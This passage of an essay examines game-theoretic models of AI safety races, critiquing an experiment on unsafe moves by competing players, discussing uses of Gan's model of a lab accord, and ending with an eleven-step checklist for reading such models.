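The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a rival plays safe for nine rounds. A player who does the same gets nine points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 if there is no setback. In the 90 percent group, that move carries a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the expected total is about 99. In the 60 percent group it is about 103, so in both groups one unsafe move has a higher expected total than playing safe throughout.

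The result in the title comes from analysis outside the registered plan. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the two-state game, in which each side may do best by copying the other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind was associated with 27 or 34 percent higher odds of an unsafe move, depending on whether the analysis accounted for first-round moves. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and only barely. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimates point the other way, since those further ahead were more likely to make another. It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind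 drives unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they never varied the amount of competition. Every race had two players and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, let alone that a third company would make matters worse. A setback also hurt only the player it happened to, while in most race models a catastrophe harms everyone. The results give some support to the premise that one company's carelessness encourages another's, but AI companies have boards, lawyers and far more to lose, so they may behave differently from online volunteers.

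### Uses for an unsurprising model

A model can be useful even if its conclusion is obvious and nobody can test it. *What's wrong with economic models*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accepts that relying on incorrect models has sometimes led to disastrous decisions, such as those made before the financial crisis. But it defends models as a way to check that an argument is consistent, tell similar hypotheses apart, and keep track of long chains of reasoning.

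Gan's analysis of the accord shows that a person cannot consistently believe that labs choose their speed for profit, that the accord changes neither the cost nor the reward of speed, and that it will still slow them down. The model can also help two people who disagree about the accord find out why. If one of them expects auditors to hold up training runs and the other doesn't, they can stop arguing about whether competition is harmful and look for cases in which an auditor has held one up. The model also provides a baseline. If labs did slow down after signing, researchers would know to look for a cause that the model leaves out.

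These uses matter more as the mathematics gets easier to produce. Gan used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to derive and check the algebra, write the code for the calibration and simulations, and edit the draft, then checked all of it. When a modeller can get a correct proof in an afternoon, the proof is weak evidence that much thought went into the premises. Cherry picking also gets easier. Suppose that one in ten plausible sets of assumptions would produce the conclusion a modeller wants. A modeller who tries 20 sets, each with an independent chance of producing it, has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that does, and can publish it with a correct proof.

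Readers can also use AI systems to check a paper, by having them replace an assumption and solve the model again, which used to take a specialist days. Gan has also put the model on a web page where anyone can run it. Authors could help by listing the versions they tried that did not give the published result. But even when an AI system solves a model correctly, premises such as that customers ignore safety or that audits never cause delays still need evidence from the world.

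### A checklist for readers

1. Before reading the results, write down the answer you expect.
2. Restate the conclusion in one plain sentence with all its conditions, including any "every", "some" or "large enough".
3. Replace the AI terms with those of another industry. If the proof still works, the direction of the result is not news, but its size or exact conditions might be.
4. Replace each doubtful assumption with an equally plausible one and solve the model again. If the conclusion reverses, look for evidence about that assumption.
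5. If the conclusion is surprising, work a small case by hand and find the step that causes the surprise.
6. Mark each number as measured, assumed, fitted or derived. Change the assumed numbers, refit the fitted ones and see how far the derived ones move.
7. If other models agree, list the assumptions they share. Models that would go wrong together count as one.
8. For a claim about a policy, find out how the policy enters the model and which of its likely effects the modeller left out.
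9. Compare the claim that people are making with your sentence from step 2. Put back any missing condition that could change the answer.
10. Name something that people could observe that would count against the claim, and find out whether anyone has looked.
11. Decide how to use the result. Cite a textbook result for the direction of an effect, but not as a discovery about AI. Use an assumed result to show which fact needs investigating. Let a substantive result change your mind if you accept its premises.
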